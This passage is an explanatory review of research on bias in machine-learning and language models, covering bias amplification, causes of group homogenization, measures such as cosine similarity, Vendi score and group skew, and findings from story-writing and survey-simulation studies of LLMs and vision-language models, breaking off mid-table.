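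They also trained a model on US census records to predict who had a high income. High-income women made up 3% of the records, and the model needed about five times as much training to classify 90% of them correctly as to classify 90% of everyone correctly. Until then, it may have been classifying them like the typical woman in the data, who had a low income. But the experiment counted high-income men as part of the majority, so it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to gender and how much to high incomes being rare.

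Larger models learned an underrepresented class with less delay. When Bachoc and colleagues removed 99% of the pictures of one class from an image collection, a model with about half a million parameters needed 450% more training to reach a given accuracy on that class than to reach it overall. A model with 42 million parameters needed 145% more.

### Bias amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a model shows a larger difference between groups than its training data do. In a well-known early example, *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to name the activity in a picture and the person doing it. Of the training pictures that showed a man or a woman cooking, 66% showed a woman. In the model's labels for new pictures, the cook was a woman 84% of the time.

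The average change was smaller. Where an activity already leaned toward one gender, the model increased that gender's share by an average of 5 percentage points. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, but the strongly gendered ones had an average increase of 7.2 points. In a second task, which linked objects with gender, the average increase was 3.6 points.

Much of this amplification could happen even if the model's probabilities were correct, because it output only the best-scoring label. Suppose the cook's gender is unclear in half of the pictures, and the model gives each of these a 66% probability of showing a woman. It will label all of them "woman". If women are also 66% of the cooks in the clear pictures, and the model labels those correctly, women will make up 83% of its cooks.

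Later studies measure different things. *BRIDGE the Gap* subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the model's predictions, so a positive result means the gap is wider in the predictions. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) compares a single model trained on both groups with separate models trained on each. It studies ridge regression, which fits a formula to data while shrinking its coefficients toward zero, and proves that sharing a model can widen the gap in accuracy even when the training data contains equal numbers of examples from each group.

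*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) uses the term "amplification" more loosely still. It examined a language model trained on medical records and found that 65.6% of the significant associations between patient groups and descriptive words ran in the opposite direction to the records. For Black patients, the figure was 80%. The audit treats this as amplification by the model itself. But a reversed association can't be an amplified version of the one in the records, and some of the reversals may come from the general text ClinicalBERT was trained on before the medical records.

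Controlled experiments on image generators can separate the effects of a model's design from those of its data. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step, on pictures of handwritten digits, 90% of them sixes and 10% nines. A model with two processing blocks produced the digits in nearly the same proportions as the training data, while deeper models produced too many sixes. Depth seems to have caused this rather than size, since a two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block model behaved like the smaller two-block model. The deeper models' images were also more diverse, so a model can underrepresent a minority and still produce more variety overall.

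Some of the amplification arises only when a model generates its output. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025) varied only the settings that trained diffusion models use to remove noise. Some settings amplified the bias in the training data and others reduced it.

Researchers often compare language models with the real world, because the training data are too large or too secret to summarize. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made this comparison for race and health and for sex and income. His method separates the ways a group difference can arise. For example, a model could exaggerate the income gap between women and men by understating women's working hours, or by giving women lower incomes than men with the same hours. A conventional program for predicting income takes working hours from real records, so only its prediction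 can add to the gap. A language model that makes up people generates their hours as well as their pay, so both can add to it.

### Does cross-entropy flatten groups?

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word. The usual measure of their error is cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. Wang and colleagues argue that this measure rewards a model for producing likelier text and therefore erases differences within groups.

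The mathematics doesn't support that explanation. Suppose 70% of a group's members give one answer to a question and 30% give another. The table shows the average cross-entropy loss for models that assign different probabilities to the more common answer.

| Probability of the common answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

If 70% of a group gives one answer to a question and the training data reflects that, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 70%. A model that always predicted the common answer would have an infinite loss, because it would give the other 30% of answers a probability of zero. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes a model for leaving out uncommon views, however many possible answers there are. A model trained with it can still reproduce text that makes a group look too uniform, because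 the loss measures how well the model matches the training data rather than the people described, but the loss by itself doesn't make groups look any more uniform than the data does.

Limited capacity could also cause flattening, but only the kind that erases differences between subgroups. Suppose 90% of one subgroup and 10% of another, equally large, subgroup give a particular answer. A model that can't tell the subgroups apart will do best by giving that answer a probability of 50% for everyone. This erases the difference between the subgroups, as Wang and colleagues fear may happen with Black and White women. But the answers for the whole group remain as varied as before, and those for each subgroup become more varied.

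Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can make a model's descriptions of a group less varied. A setting called temperature controls how strongly decoding favors likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words according to its probabilities. At 0.5, an answer with a probability of 70% appears 84% of the time, and near 0 it almost always appears.

However, a low temperature can't explain the results of Wang and colleagues. They asked four models to answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the results with answers from 3,200 people. At a temperature of 1, the models' answers varied less than people's on almost every measure. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of four measures.

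All four models had also been through post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of web text into a chatbot. Even Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was fine-tuned, though on conversations without the usual moralizing answers. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of cross-entropy on web text from the effects of post-training. That would require comparing models before and after post-training.

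### Post-training and next-word uncertainty

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Unlike next-word prediction, this method doesn't reward a model for matching the full range of answers. If raters liked the common answer in the table even slightly better, a model trained only to maximize its ratings would give that answer every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens this effect. If training with both the ratings and the penalty doubles the odds of the common answer, its share rises from 70% to 82%.

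Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, tested ten open models on tasks that people had already done, such as choosing the color that goes best with a word like "chalk". The models trained on human or AI preferences mostly gave less varied answers than versions without such training, although some of Google's Gemma models were exceptions. On the color task, none of the ten models gave answers as varied as people's. A few models without preference training did match people's variety on a second task, which asked about similarities between animals or between politicians.

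*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites other studies in which post-training made models less creative, worse at behaving randomly and less varied in their language. Together, these findings make post-training a more likely cause of flattening than cross-entropy. But the color and similarity tasks did not concern protected groups, and a general loss of variety would not by itself make one group look more uniform than another. Post-training can also change how a model depicts a group rather than how much the depictions vary. For example, Gadhia and colleagues found that later versions of OLMo 3 wrote about female workers more often.

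A model might homogenize some groups more than others because it has fewer plausible next words when it writes about them. Lee and Jeon (2025) tested this in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, using six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model wrote 30-word stories about Black men, Black women, White men and White women from 200 prompt templates. For every token, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates and calculated their entropy, which is low when the model strongly favors one candidate.

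None of the six models showed a significant difference in entropy between stories about women and men, although most of them wrote more similar stories about women. Racial differences were consistent in only two models and went in opposite directions. In the paper's main table, entropy was about 5% lower for Black than for White characters in DeepSeek-V3 and about 5% higher in a smaller model called Chocolatine. (The text gives a different figure for Chocolatine, and reports a racial difference for GPT-4.1 that the table does not support.)

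Equal entropy doesn't mean the stories are equally varied in content. A model choosing between "glad" and "happy" can be just as uncertain as one choosing between "nurse" and "pilot", but only the second choice changes what kind of person the character is. Lee and Jeon's result makes it unlikely that the models have fewer words to choose from when they write about women. It also helps explain why raising the temperature, which makes every word choice more random, hasn't removed the difference between groups. Lee and Jeon suspect that the cause is the training data or the models' internal representations, but they didn't test either.

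## How the distortion is measured

Lee and Jeon compared the similarity of texts and the uncertainty about words. Other measures include how close a group's members lie to their average and how far apart two groups are.

A small dataset shows the differences. The four applicants have true scores of (60, 80), (70, 50), (80, 70) and (90, 40). The comparison group is four people with the same interview scores but test scores 10 points lower, at (50, 80), (60, 50), (70, 70) and (80, 40), so the two groups are equally varied. Suppose the records distort the first group with a pull strength of 0.5, either toward the exemplar at (90, 40) or toward the group's own centroid at (75, 60). Both pulls halve every distance within the group.

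### Spread within a group

The most common measure in studies of language models is the mean pairwise cosine similarity. Researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair of group members and take the average. A higher value means the model represents the group as more uniform.

The trace of the covariance matrix is based on distances instead. A covariance matrix lists how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and its trace is the sum of the features' variances. For the applicants, the test has a variance of 125 and the interview has a variance of 250, so the group's variance is 375.

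The Vendi score estimates how many distinct members a group effectively has:

V = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The values of λ are the eigenvalues of a table of the similarities between every pair of members, with each entry divided by the number of members. They sum to 1. If all four applicants were identical, one eigenvalue would be 1 and the rest 0, so V would be 1. If they had nothing in common, each eigenvalue would be 1/4 and V would be 4. With cosine similarity and only two features, V can't exceed 2.

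Two other measures need categories, such as answers to a survey question. The probability of differentiation is the chance that two random draws from a group fall into different categories:

P = 1 − Σ p²

where each p is the share of members in one category. The variation ratio, which *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) uses, is the share of members outside the most common category. For the table, the applicants' test scores are sorted into bands of ten points.

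| Measure | True scores | After either pull | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.949 |
| Trace of the covariance matrix | 375 | 94 | 375 |
| Vendi score | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Probability of differentiation | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Variation ratio | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

All five measures detect the pull, but cosine similarity and the Vendi score also make the undistorted applicants look slightly more uniform than the comparison group, even though the two groups have exactly the same shape. Both measures depend here on directions from the origin, and the applicants' higher test scores place them in more similar directions. A small gap in cosine similarity can therefore reflect where two groups lie rather than how varied they are.

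The last two measures depend on the choice of categories. If each band were one point wide, no two applicants would share a score before or after the pull, so neither measure would change. Both would be zero throughout with a single band from 50 to 99.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues used several measures and trusted a result more when different measures agreed. One measure, the determinant of the covariance matrix, changes far more than the trace does. The pull divides the applicants' determinant by 16, and would divide it by 2^200 if there were 100 features. The determinant is also zero whenever one feature is the same for everyone, however much the others vary.

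### Pull toward the center

Spread alone doesn't show where a group's members have moved. Zhong and colleagues measured this movement with the World Values Survey. They gave language models a short profile of each of 1,000 respondents, including age, education and occupation, and had the models answer 55 of the survey's questions as that respondent would. Each set of answers is a point in a 55-dimensional space.

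For a given person, let h be the person's own answers and m the model's. Let c be the group's centroid, for which Zhong and colleagues took the median human answer to each question. Writing |m − c| for the distance from m to c, they define three measures:

- Homogenization rate = the share of people for whom |m − c| is smaller than |h − c|
- Centroid pull = the average of |m − c| − |h − c|
- Variance ratio = the standard deviation of the model's answers within the group, divided by that of the people's answers

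A negative centroid pull means the model's answers lie closer to the centroid than the people's do. Despite its name, the variance ratio compares standard deviations, so a pull of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.5, not 0.25.

The next table shows these measures for the applicants, with their true scores as h and their distorted records as m. It also includes three measures defined in the following paragraphs.

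| Measure | Pull toward the exemplar | Pull toward the centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization rate | 25% | 100% |
| Centroid pull | −5.1 | −9.0 |
| Variance ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of group distances | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Group skew | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Association with the test (0.35 for the true scores) | 1.07 | 0.42 |

The homogenization rate mostly misses the pull toward the exemplar, although this pull removes as much variety as the other pull. Only the applicant at (60, 80) ends up closer to the group's true centroid, while one applicant ends up farther away and two stay at the same distance. A low rate therefore does not prove that a model is free of the kind of stereotyping Abbasi and colleagues describe.

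The rate also does not measure how far people move. A pull of just 1% toward the centroid would still give a rate of 100%. Centroid pull does measure this distance, but its value depends on the number of questions and their answer scales, so it is hard to compare across surveys.

### Distance between groups

To measure exaggeration, Zhong and colleagues divide the distance between two groups' centroids in the model's answers by the same distance in the people's answers. A ratio above 1 means the model makes the groups look more different than they are. They use Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences on each feature. The applicants' true centroid is 10 points from the comparison group's. The pull toward the exemplar moves it to (82.5, 50), which is 17.5 points away on the test and 10 in the interview. The total is 27.5 points, so the ratio is 2.75. With straight-line distance, the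 ratio would be about 2.

Friedler and colleagues combine changes between groups and changes within them in one number, the group skew:

group skew = distortion between groups / average distortion within groups

The numerator treats each group as a single point and measures how much the distances between these points change from the construct space to the observed space. The denominator measures how much the distances between members of the same group change, averaged over the groups. Both use the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets only by their internal distances, so shifting a whole group does not change the denominator. Friedler and colleagues define structural bias as a skew above a chosen threshold.

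The pull toward the exemplar increases the Wasserstein distance between the two groups from 10 to 21, which gives a numerator of 2.74 in Friedler and colleagues' formula. The within-group distortion is 5.64 for the applicants and zero for the comparison group, an average of 2.82, so the skew is 0.97. This would fall just short of a threshold of 1, even though the distance more than doubles, because the homogenization caused by the pull makes the denominator larger. If the applicants' test scores all rose by 10 points instead, the denominator would be zero and the skew infinite. Friedler and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by first shifting every point slightly at random.

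Group skew therefore measures exaggeration, and homogenization lowers the score. It is more useful for reasoning about distortion than for auditing a real system, because calculating it requires knowing everyone's position in the construct space, which nobody can observe.

### Association with traits

Another family of measures tests which traits lie near a group in a model's representations. These measures developed from the word-embedding association test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017 and modeled on the Implicit Association Test. The Implicit Association Test uses people's reaction times to infer how strongly they connect two ideas. Brunet and colleagues report that Caliskan's team found that word embeddings trained on large collections of text reproduced the biases the reaction-time test had found in people.

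The test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. In an example from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), X contains words like "programmer" and "engineer", Y "nurse" and "teacher", A "he" and "man", and B "she" and "woman". The association of a single target word w is

s(w) = average cosine similarity of w to the words in A − average cosine similarity of w to the words in B

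and the effect size is

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

The same calculation works for the applicants, with the two groups as X and Y and the directions of the test and interview axes as A and B. The true scores give an effect size of 0.35, which means the applicants lean more toward the test than the comparison group does. Pulling the applicants toward the exemplar, who did well on the test and badly in the interview, raises the effect size to 1.07.

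The pull toward the centroid also raises the effect size, from 0.35 to 0.42. The applicants' average association hardly changes, but the standard deviation in the denominator falls. Homogenization alone can therefore increase the effect size.

Researchers use a permutation test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. There are 70 ways to divide the eight people into two groups of four. With the true scores, 24 of the 70 divisions produce a difference in association at least as large as the real grouping does, so chance could easily explain the difference. After the pull toward the exemplar, only 6 of the 70 divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real grouping does.

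Zhong and colleagues apply the same idea to the homogenization rate by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. They need this comparison because a model that gave everyone the same bland answers might have a high rate however the respondents were grouped. If the real labels give a higher rate than 95% of the shuffled ones, that is evidence that the model's answers depend on the groups. Zhong and colleagues ran 42 of these tests, covering seven models and six attributes. About two would pass by chance, so they also checked the results against a stricter threshold of about 0.1% rather than 5%.

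An association test alone cannot show whether an embedding's associations are accurate. Most nurses are women, so an embedding that places "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he" may reflect the real proportion, exaggerate it or understate it. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the score also mixes beliefs that writers state openly with associations that they reveal unintentionally, so it measures neither properly.

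Some later measures have much more serious faults. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) tested 24 older language models on sentences about 13 marginalized groups. People had rated each sentence from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful). The study divided each sentence's perplexity, which is high when a model assigns the sentence a low probability, by its harm rating. A model's safety score is the share of comparisons in which a harmful sentence has a higher result than a benign one.

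Dividing perplexity by the harm rating penalizes a model regardless of what it has learned. If a model gives a perplexity of 40 to a sentence rated 4 and a perplexity of 20 to a sentence rated 1, the results are 10 and 20. The model fails the comparison even though it assigns the harmful sentence a lower likelihood. On average, all seven model families assigned harmful sentences a lower likelihood than benign ones, yet every model scored below 0.5 for every group.

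### Separate encoders and overlapping pairs

To measure how similar a model's stories are, researchers usually turn each story into an embedding with a second model, called an encoder. Lee and colleagues used BERT to embed stories written by ChatGPT. Their result describes how BERT represents ChatGPT's stories. It is only indirect evidence of how ChatGPT itself represents the groups, because a model can represent a group as varied and still write formulaic stories about it.

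The encoder may also homogenize some groups more than others. BERT learned from human-written text, and the embeddings of rare names are already closer together than those of common ones. If stories about Black women repeat "African American" more often than stories about White women repeat "White American", the repetition could also raise the measured similarity of the stories about Black women, even if the plots were equally varied.

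Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with another layer of BERT, two layers of a related model and three encoders designed for comparing sentences. The racial differences appeared every time, while the gender differences within racial groups varied somewhat. The main result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one encoder. These checks can't rule out a bias that the encoders share, however, because all of them learned from large amounts of human text.

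Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring without an encoder. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4 complete descriptions of situations with a single word or expression and calculated the probability of differentiation directly from the answers. It found no consistent difference between groups, so encoders may have created part of the earlier differences. But a one-word answer leaves far less room for stereotypes than a story does, and the two kinds of study may also measure different behavior.

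Pairwise measures also have a statistical weakness. Lee and colleagues collected 500 texts per prompt, which make 124,750 pairs, and their statistical model treated each pair as an independent observation. But each text appears in 499 pairs, so one unusual text affects all of them. Across all the prompts, the analysis had nearly 13 million pairs from 52,000 texts, and its margins of error were too small to draw on a chart. The true uncertainty must be larger. A sounder method is to resample whole texts, or all the answers that concern one name, and see how much the result changes.

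### The missing population

A model distorts a group's variation only if it portrays the group as more or less varied than it actually is. Lee and colleagues used invented characters, which have no actual variation to check against, so they could only compare one group with another. Guinote and colleagues found that people without power were less varied, and Lee's method would flag a model that portrayed such a difference correctly. It would also miss the distortion in a model that homogenized every group equally.

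Surveys of real people provide a baseline for a model's answers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* uses an election survey in which 40% of demographic subgroups were nearly unanimous about abortion, with more than 95% of members giving the same answer. GPT-4's figure was 80%, and without the survey, all of that agreement might be attributed to the model. The survey figure may itself be too high, because a subgroup with only two or three respondents can easily be unanimous by chance.

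The human answers have their own errors. Zhong and colleagues point out that their respondents stated their values only once, may have forgotten things and may have given the answers they thought respectable. If trying to seem respectable makes answers more alike, the survey understates how much people's values vary, and a model that copied the answers perfectly would still homogenize people.

### When a good guess looks like a stereotype

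Zhong and colleagues compare a model's homogenization rate with a human baseline of 50%. They obtained this baseline by replacing each person's answers with those of another member of the same group. About half of the replacements were closer to the group's centroid than the original answers, as expected, since neither person is more typical than the other on average. The researchers interpret rates above 50% as stereotyping.

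But answering near the centroid makes sense for a model that has only a person's age, education and similar facts. Suppose someone has to guess the applicants' scores and knows only which group they belong to. Guessing (75, 60) for everyone gives an average squared error of 375, the lowest possible for any single guess, and a homogenization rate of 100%. Copying the scores of a randomly chosen member gives an average squared error of 750 and, in a large group, a rate of about 50%. So the predictor that matches the baseline has twice the average squared error of the one that would be counted as stereotyping.

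The permutation test doesn't answer this objection, because a sensible guess also depends on the group labels. Zhong and colleagues reply that the models aren't simply optimizing for accuracy, and cite Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Once it had the profiles, its answers matched people's answers less well (the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.55) but still lay closer to the centroid for 69% of people. This shows that a model can homogenize people without becoming more accurate, but it is weak evidence about the five models whose accuracy improved. Lower accuracy also doesn't rule out a sensible guess, since such a guess can be wrong.

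The ratio of group distances offers better evidence. If a model guessed each person's answers as well as the profile allowed, its average for a group would match the group's real average, and the ratio would be about 1. If the model was unsure how the groups differed, its best guesses would be closer to the overall average, and the ratio would be below 1. Good guessing therefore can't explain a ratio well above 1. Zhong and colleagues found ratios above 1 for five of their seven models.

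A second check is to give the model evidence about an individual. As with shrinkage in test scores, the pull toward the group should weaken as this evidence accumulates, and the model's answers should move toward that person's own. A falling homogenization rate isn't enough to show this, because random answers would also lie far from the centroid.

Whether a guess near the centroid is a fault also depends on the task. A researcher who wants 1,000 simulated respondents needs their answers to vary as people's do, so 1,000 copies of the average would be useless. But when a model has to make a single guess about a stranger, the average may be the best available answer, even though the person may still resent it.

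### Effects on people

None of these measures shows whether a distortion harms anyone. Chien and Danks found that nearly all definitions of representational harm refer to observable behavior, such as demeaning language or discrimination. They argue that such behavior is only a symptom of the harm, which consists of changes in what people believe, feel and consider possible for themselves. Two systems that produce equally stereotyped text could have very different effects, because readers may reject what they read.

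In an example from Chien and Danks, someone chats with a language model about soccer, and the model's first list of stars gives the impression that soccer stars are men. A girl who plays soccer might come to think less of her own ability, even though nobody loses a job or a loan. Chien and Danks suggest measuring such effects with existing psychological questionnaires, such as a four-question scale of perceived competence or a 23-question scale of feelings of inadequacy.

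Chien and Danks acknowledge that measuring changes in users' minds with questionnaires would be difficult. Users would have to answer the questions both before and after a conversation, and those who agreed might not be typical. Some effects might take years to appear, and by then it would be hard to attribute them to one conversation. The developer would need to know users' gender or race, which many would rather not disclose, and not every questionnaire works in every language. Chien and Danks therefore expect that researchers will often have to infer what has changed in people's minds from their behavior.

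Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, tested some of these effects on Americans, using errors in image search. They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects Americans associate with women or men. Only 13 objects, including handbags and ties, were judged stereotypical by more than half of the people asked about them, and 18 were judged stereotypical by nobody. Zhao and colleagues had used the links between women and forks and between men and keyboards as examples of bias amplification, but only 1 of 26 people thought forks were stereotypically linked to women, and none of 15 thought keyboards were linked to men. A statistic that counts every gendered association will therefore include many that people don't recognize as stereotypes.

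Next, 600 people saw a page of search results with one of three kinds of error. On some pages, the search had wrongly found ovens in pictures of women, which reinforces a stereotype. On others, it had wrongly found ovens in pictures of men, which violates the stereotype, or bowls in pictures of women, which is neutral. There were no significant differences in participants' beliefs and attitudes afterwards, or in how they labeled pictures. A single exposure may be too weak to shift beliefs that people have held for years. Participants' beliefs did change slightly in the experiments of Guilbeault and colleagues, where they searched for many occupations.

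Another 100 participants rated stereotype-reinforcing errors as 0.62 points more personally harmful than neutral ones on a scale from 0 to 9. The difference was 1.06 points among women and a statistically insignificant 0.18 among men.

In a larger study with 300 participants, women again objected more to errors that reinforced stereotypes than to errors that violated them, but men objected more to the violations. Much of the men's objection concerned things people wear, such as lipstick or a skirt wrongly detected on a man. Wang, Bai and colleagues suspect that some men felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the reaction reflects hostility to transgender people. If so, they argue, designers should give it less weight. A measure based only on how much users object would give a better score to a system that avoids detecting lipstick on men.

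## What tests of language and vision-language models have found

Most tested models portray some groups as more uniform than others, and many also exaggerate the differences between groups. Which groups a model portrays as more uniform depends on the model and on how the input indicates a person's identity. Some results reverse when the input uses a photograph instead of a written label.

### Stories about named groups

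In July 2023, Lee and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) write 52,000 texts of about 30 words each. Every prompt named one of eight groups of Americans (African, Asian, Hispanic or White men or women) and one of 13 formats, such as a biography, a social media profile or a horror story. Texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about White Americans were. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.037 standard deviations more similar to each other than texts about men were, and the gender difference was not significant among White Americans.

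These differences are modest. If the similarity scores followed bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For women and men, the figure would be 51%.

The most similar pair of stories about African American men suggests one source of the racial gap. Both begin "In a world divided by prejudice, he" and describe a man whose compassion helps others rise above it. People tend to mention that someone belongs to a minority when it is relevant to their subject, so a prompt that mentions it may lead a model to write about race. Stories on the same subject will resemble each other, even if the model could write many other kinds of story about the same people.

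Lee and Jeon made a similar comparison with six newer models. In five of them, stories about Black characters were more similar to one another than stories about White characters were. Chocolatine, a small open model, showed the reverse. Stories about women were more similar than stories about men in every model except a compressed version of phi-4, another small open model.

Gender mattered more in this test than in the 2023 study. In all three GPT models, stories about White women were more similar to one another than stories about Black men were. In five of the six models, the gender gap was larger among White characters than among Black ones, whereas in the 2023 study White Americans were the only group without a gender gap. The two studies used different prompts and models, so the reason for the change is unclear. Text length may also matter, since *Probability of Differentiation Reveals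 Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* found no consistent gap between groups when GPT-4 answered with a single word or expression.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of groups in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. They had five open models describe themselves as a person from one of 15 groups, each combining a gender with a race or ethnicity. Self-descriptions in nonbinary roles varied the least and contained the most words that distinguished them from descriptions of White or male characters. Those in male roles were among the most varied. Descriptions in Hispanic and Middle Eastern roles varied less than those in other racial or ethnic roles and also contained more distinctive words.

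The models also sometimes switched languages, although all the prompts were in English. Up to 10.5% of the texts they wrote in Hispanic roles were mainly in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. Few Hispanic Americans would answer an English question about themselves in Spanish, even though many speak it, so this looks like exaggeration as well as homogenization. However, Lutz and colleagues had no self-descriptions by real people for comparison. They also rescaled the scores within each model, so their results show how the groups rank but not how large the gaps are.

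### Stories about faces

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so researchers can show it a person without naming the person's race or gender. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) did this with four models in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*. They chose 40 photographs, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women, all with neutral expressions and the same lighting and background. For each photograph, every model wrote 50 short stories about the person's typical day.

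In all four models, stories about women were more alike than stories about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. In three of the four, stories about White people were more alike than stories about Black people, by at least 0.15 standard deviations, and the fourth showed no significant racial difference. Most models showed the opposite racial pattern when the prompt named the race. Differences between models can't fully explain the reversal, because it also occurred in GPT-4 Turbo, which was used in both tests. Its stories about Black characters were more alike than its stories about White characters when the prompt named their race, but less alike when the prompt showed their faces.

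A written label may prompt the model to write about race, while a photograph lets it write about something else. The prompts also differed in other ways. One prompt in the text-only study asked for a moral dilemma, while the photo study asked for an ordinary day. The photo study also used only ten faces per group, so the stories about White people could be more alike just because those ten people happened to look more alike than the ten Black people.

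The researchers also had 415 people rate how typical each face looked for its race and gender. In all four models, faces that looked more typical of their gender led to more similar stories. Racial typicality had no clear effect in three models, but in Llama 3.2, more racially typical faces led to less similar stories.

A model can write varied stories about a group and still stereotype it. All four models associated basketball more with Black people than with White people, even though most of them wrote more varied stories about Black people. Other racial associations, such as those with art or health care, differed from model to model. Some associations didn't match any familiar stereotype. For example, GPT-4 Turbo linked basketball more with women than with men.

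*Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2024) tested the effect of racial typicality using computer-generated faces. Each pair of images showed the same fictional person with more and less typically Black features, against the same gray background. Three models wrote more similar stories about the faces with more typically Black features, by 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations. In GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, the effect was mostly confined to women. All three models also wrote more similar stories about Black women than about Black men, by 0.15 to 0.63 standard deviations.

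Lee and Jeon suggest that their edited images gave them better control than real photographs, which differ in many other ways. But their method of choosing images allows another explanation for the results. Human raters had classed some of the less typical faces as multiracial or of no clear race. A model might have taken some of these people for members of other groups and varied its stories accordingly, without stereotyping the more typical faces any more strongly. The experiment included no White faces, so it doesn't contradict the finding that stories about White people were more uniform.

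### Answers compared with people's

Wang and colleagues had four models from 2023 answer questions as members of 16 American groups, then compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. Some questions were about what life is like for a member of the group. Others called for a political opinion, a judgment on whether a message was offensive, or a more positive version of a text. The researchers collected 100 answers per group from each source for each question.

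The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five points on a scale, even in 100 answers. This last result may be exaggerated, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers. If GPT-3.5 chose certain points too often, the models would look less varied than they were. But the models' texts were also less varied when compared directly, so the placement method can't explain the whole difference.

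In answers about being nonbinary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if all nonbinary people had the same experience. The human participants disagreed about what being nonbinary involves, and one used both "he" and "they". The models also portrayed White men with too little variety, so these results show that models homogenize people in general, but are weaker evidence that they homogenize some groups more than others.

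Wang and colleagues also had people answer as they imagined a member of another group would, then checked whether a model's answers were more like those of the group's members or those of the outsiders imitating them. On the question about daily life, four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people.

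The pattern varied with the question. Of the 48 comparisons per group on politics, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 for nonbinary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The tasks of judging and rewriting messages showed no such effect, partly because identity made little difference to anyone's answers. Because all six measures used the same answers, 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 independent experiments would be.

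In one answer to a question about immigration policy, GPT-4 took the role of a person with impaired vision and explained that it could not see images of crowds at the border. A blind person could say this, but probably has other opinions on immigration. The model treated the group's distinguishing trait as relevant to an unrelated subject, as one would expect if it had learned about blind people mainly from texts about blindness.

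In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared stereotypes about 50 groups in ratings from five open models and 193 people. The groups combined several traits, such as race, gender identity and sexual orientation. The models rated marginalized groups, including Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the human raters did, and rated White, heterosexual men who are not transgender more positively.

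The Wasserstein distance between the models' ratings and people's was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline taken from variation within the human ratings. All five models also matched people's ratings much less closely for some groups than for others. The gaps by race, disability, nationality, language and socioeconomic status exceeded the researchers' threshold.

This result shows where models place a group, but not how much variation they represent among its members. It also depends on the human ratings being sincere. Some of the 193 raters may have softened their opinions of marginalized groups because researchers would read them. A model that reproduced what people write elsewhere would then look more biased than the raters, even if it had added no bias to what it learned.

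### Pull toward the group's center

Zhong and colleagues first asked seven models 55 questions without describing anyone, which gave one set of default answers per model. They then gave the models the profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents and asked the same questions. In another version, GPT-5 played the respondent, and the facts from the profile came up in a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments.

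The correlations in the table show how closely a model's answers matched each person's, on average. The human baseline for the homogenization rate is 50%. The last two columns come from the version with profiles. In those columns, 1 means no distortion, within groups for the variance ratio and between groups for the ratio of group distances.

| Model | Correlation, no profile | Correlation, profile | Homogenization rate, profile | Homogenization rate, conversation | Variance ratio | Ratio of group distances |
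|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55.3% | 43.8% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
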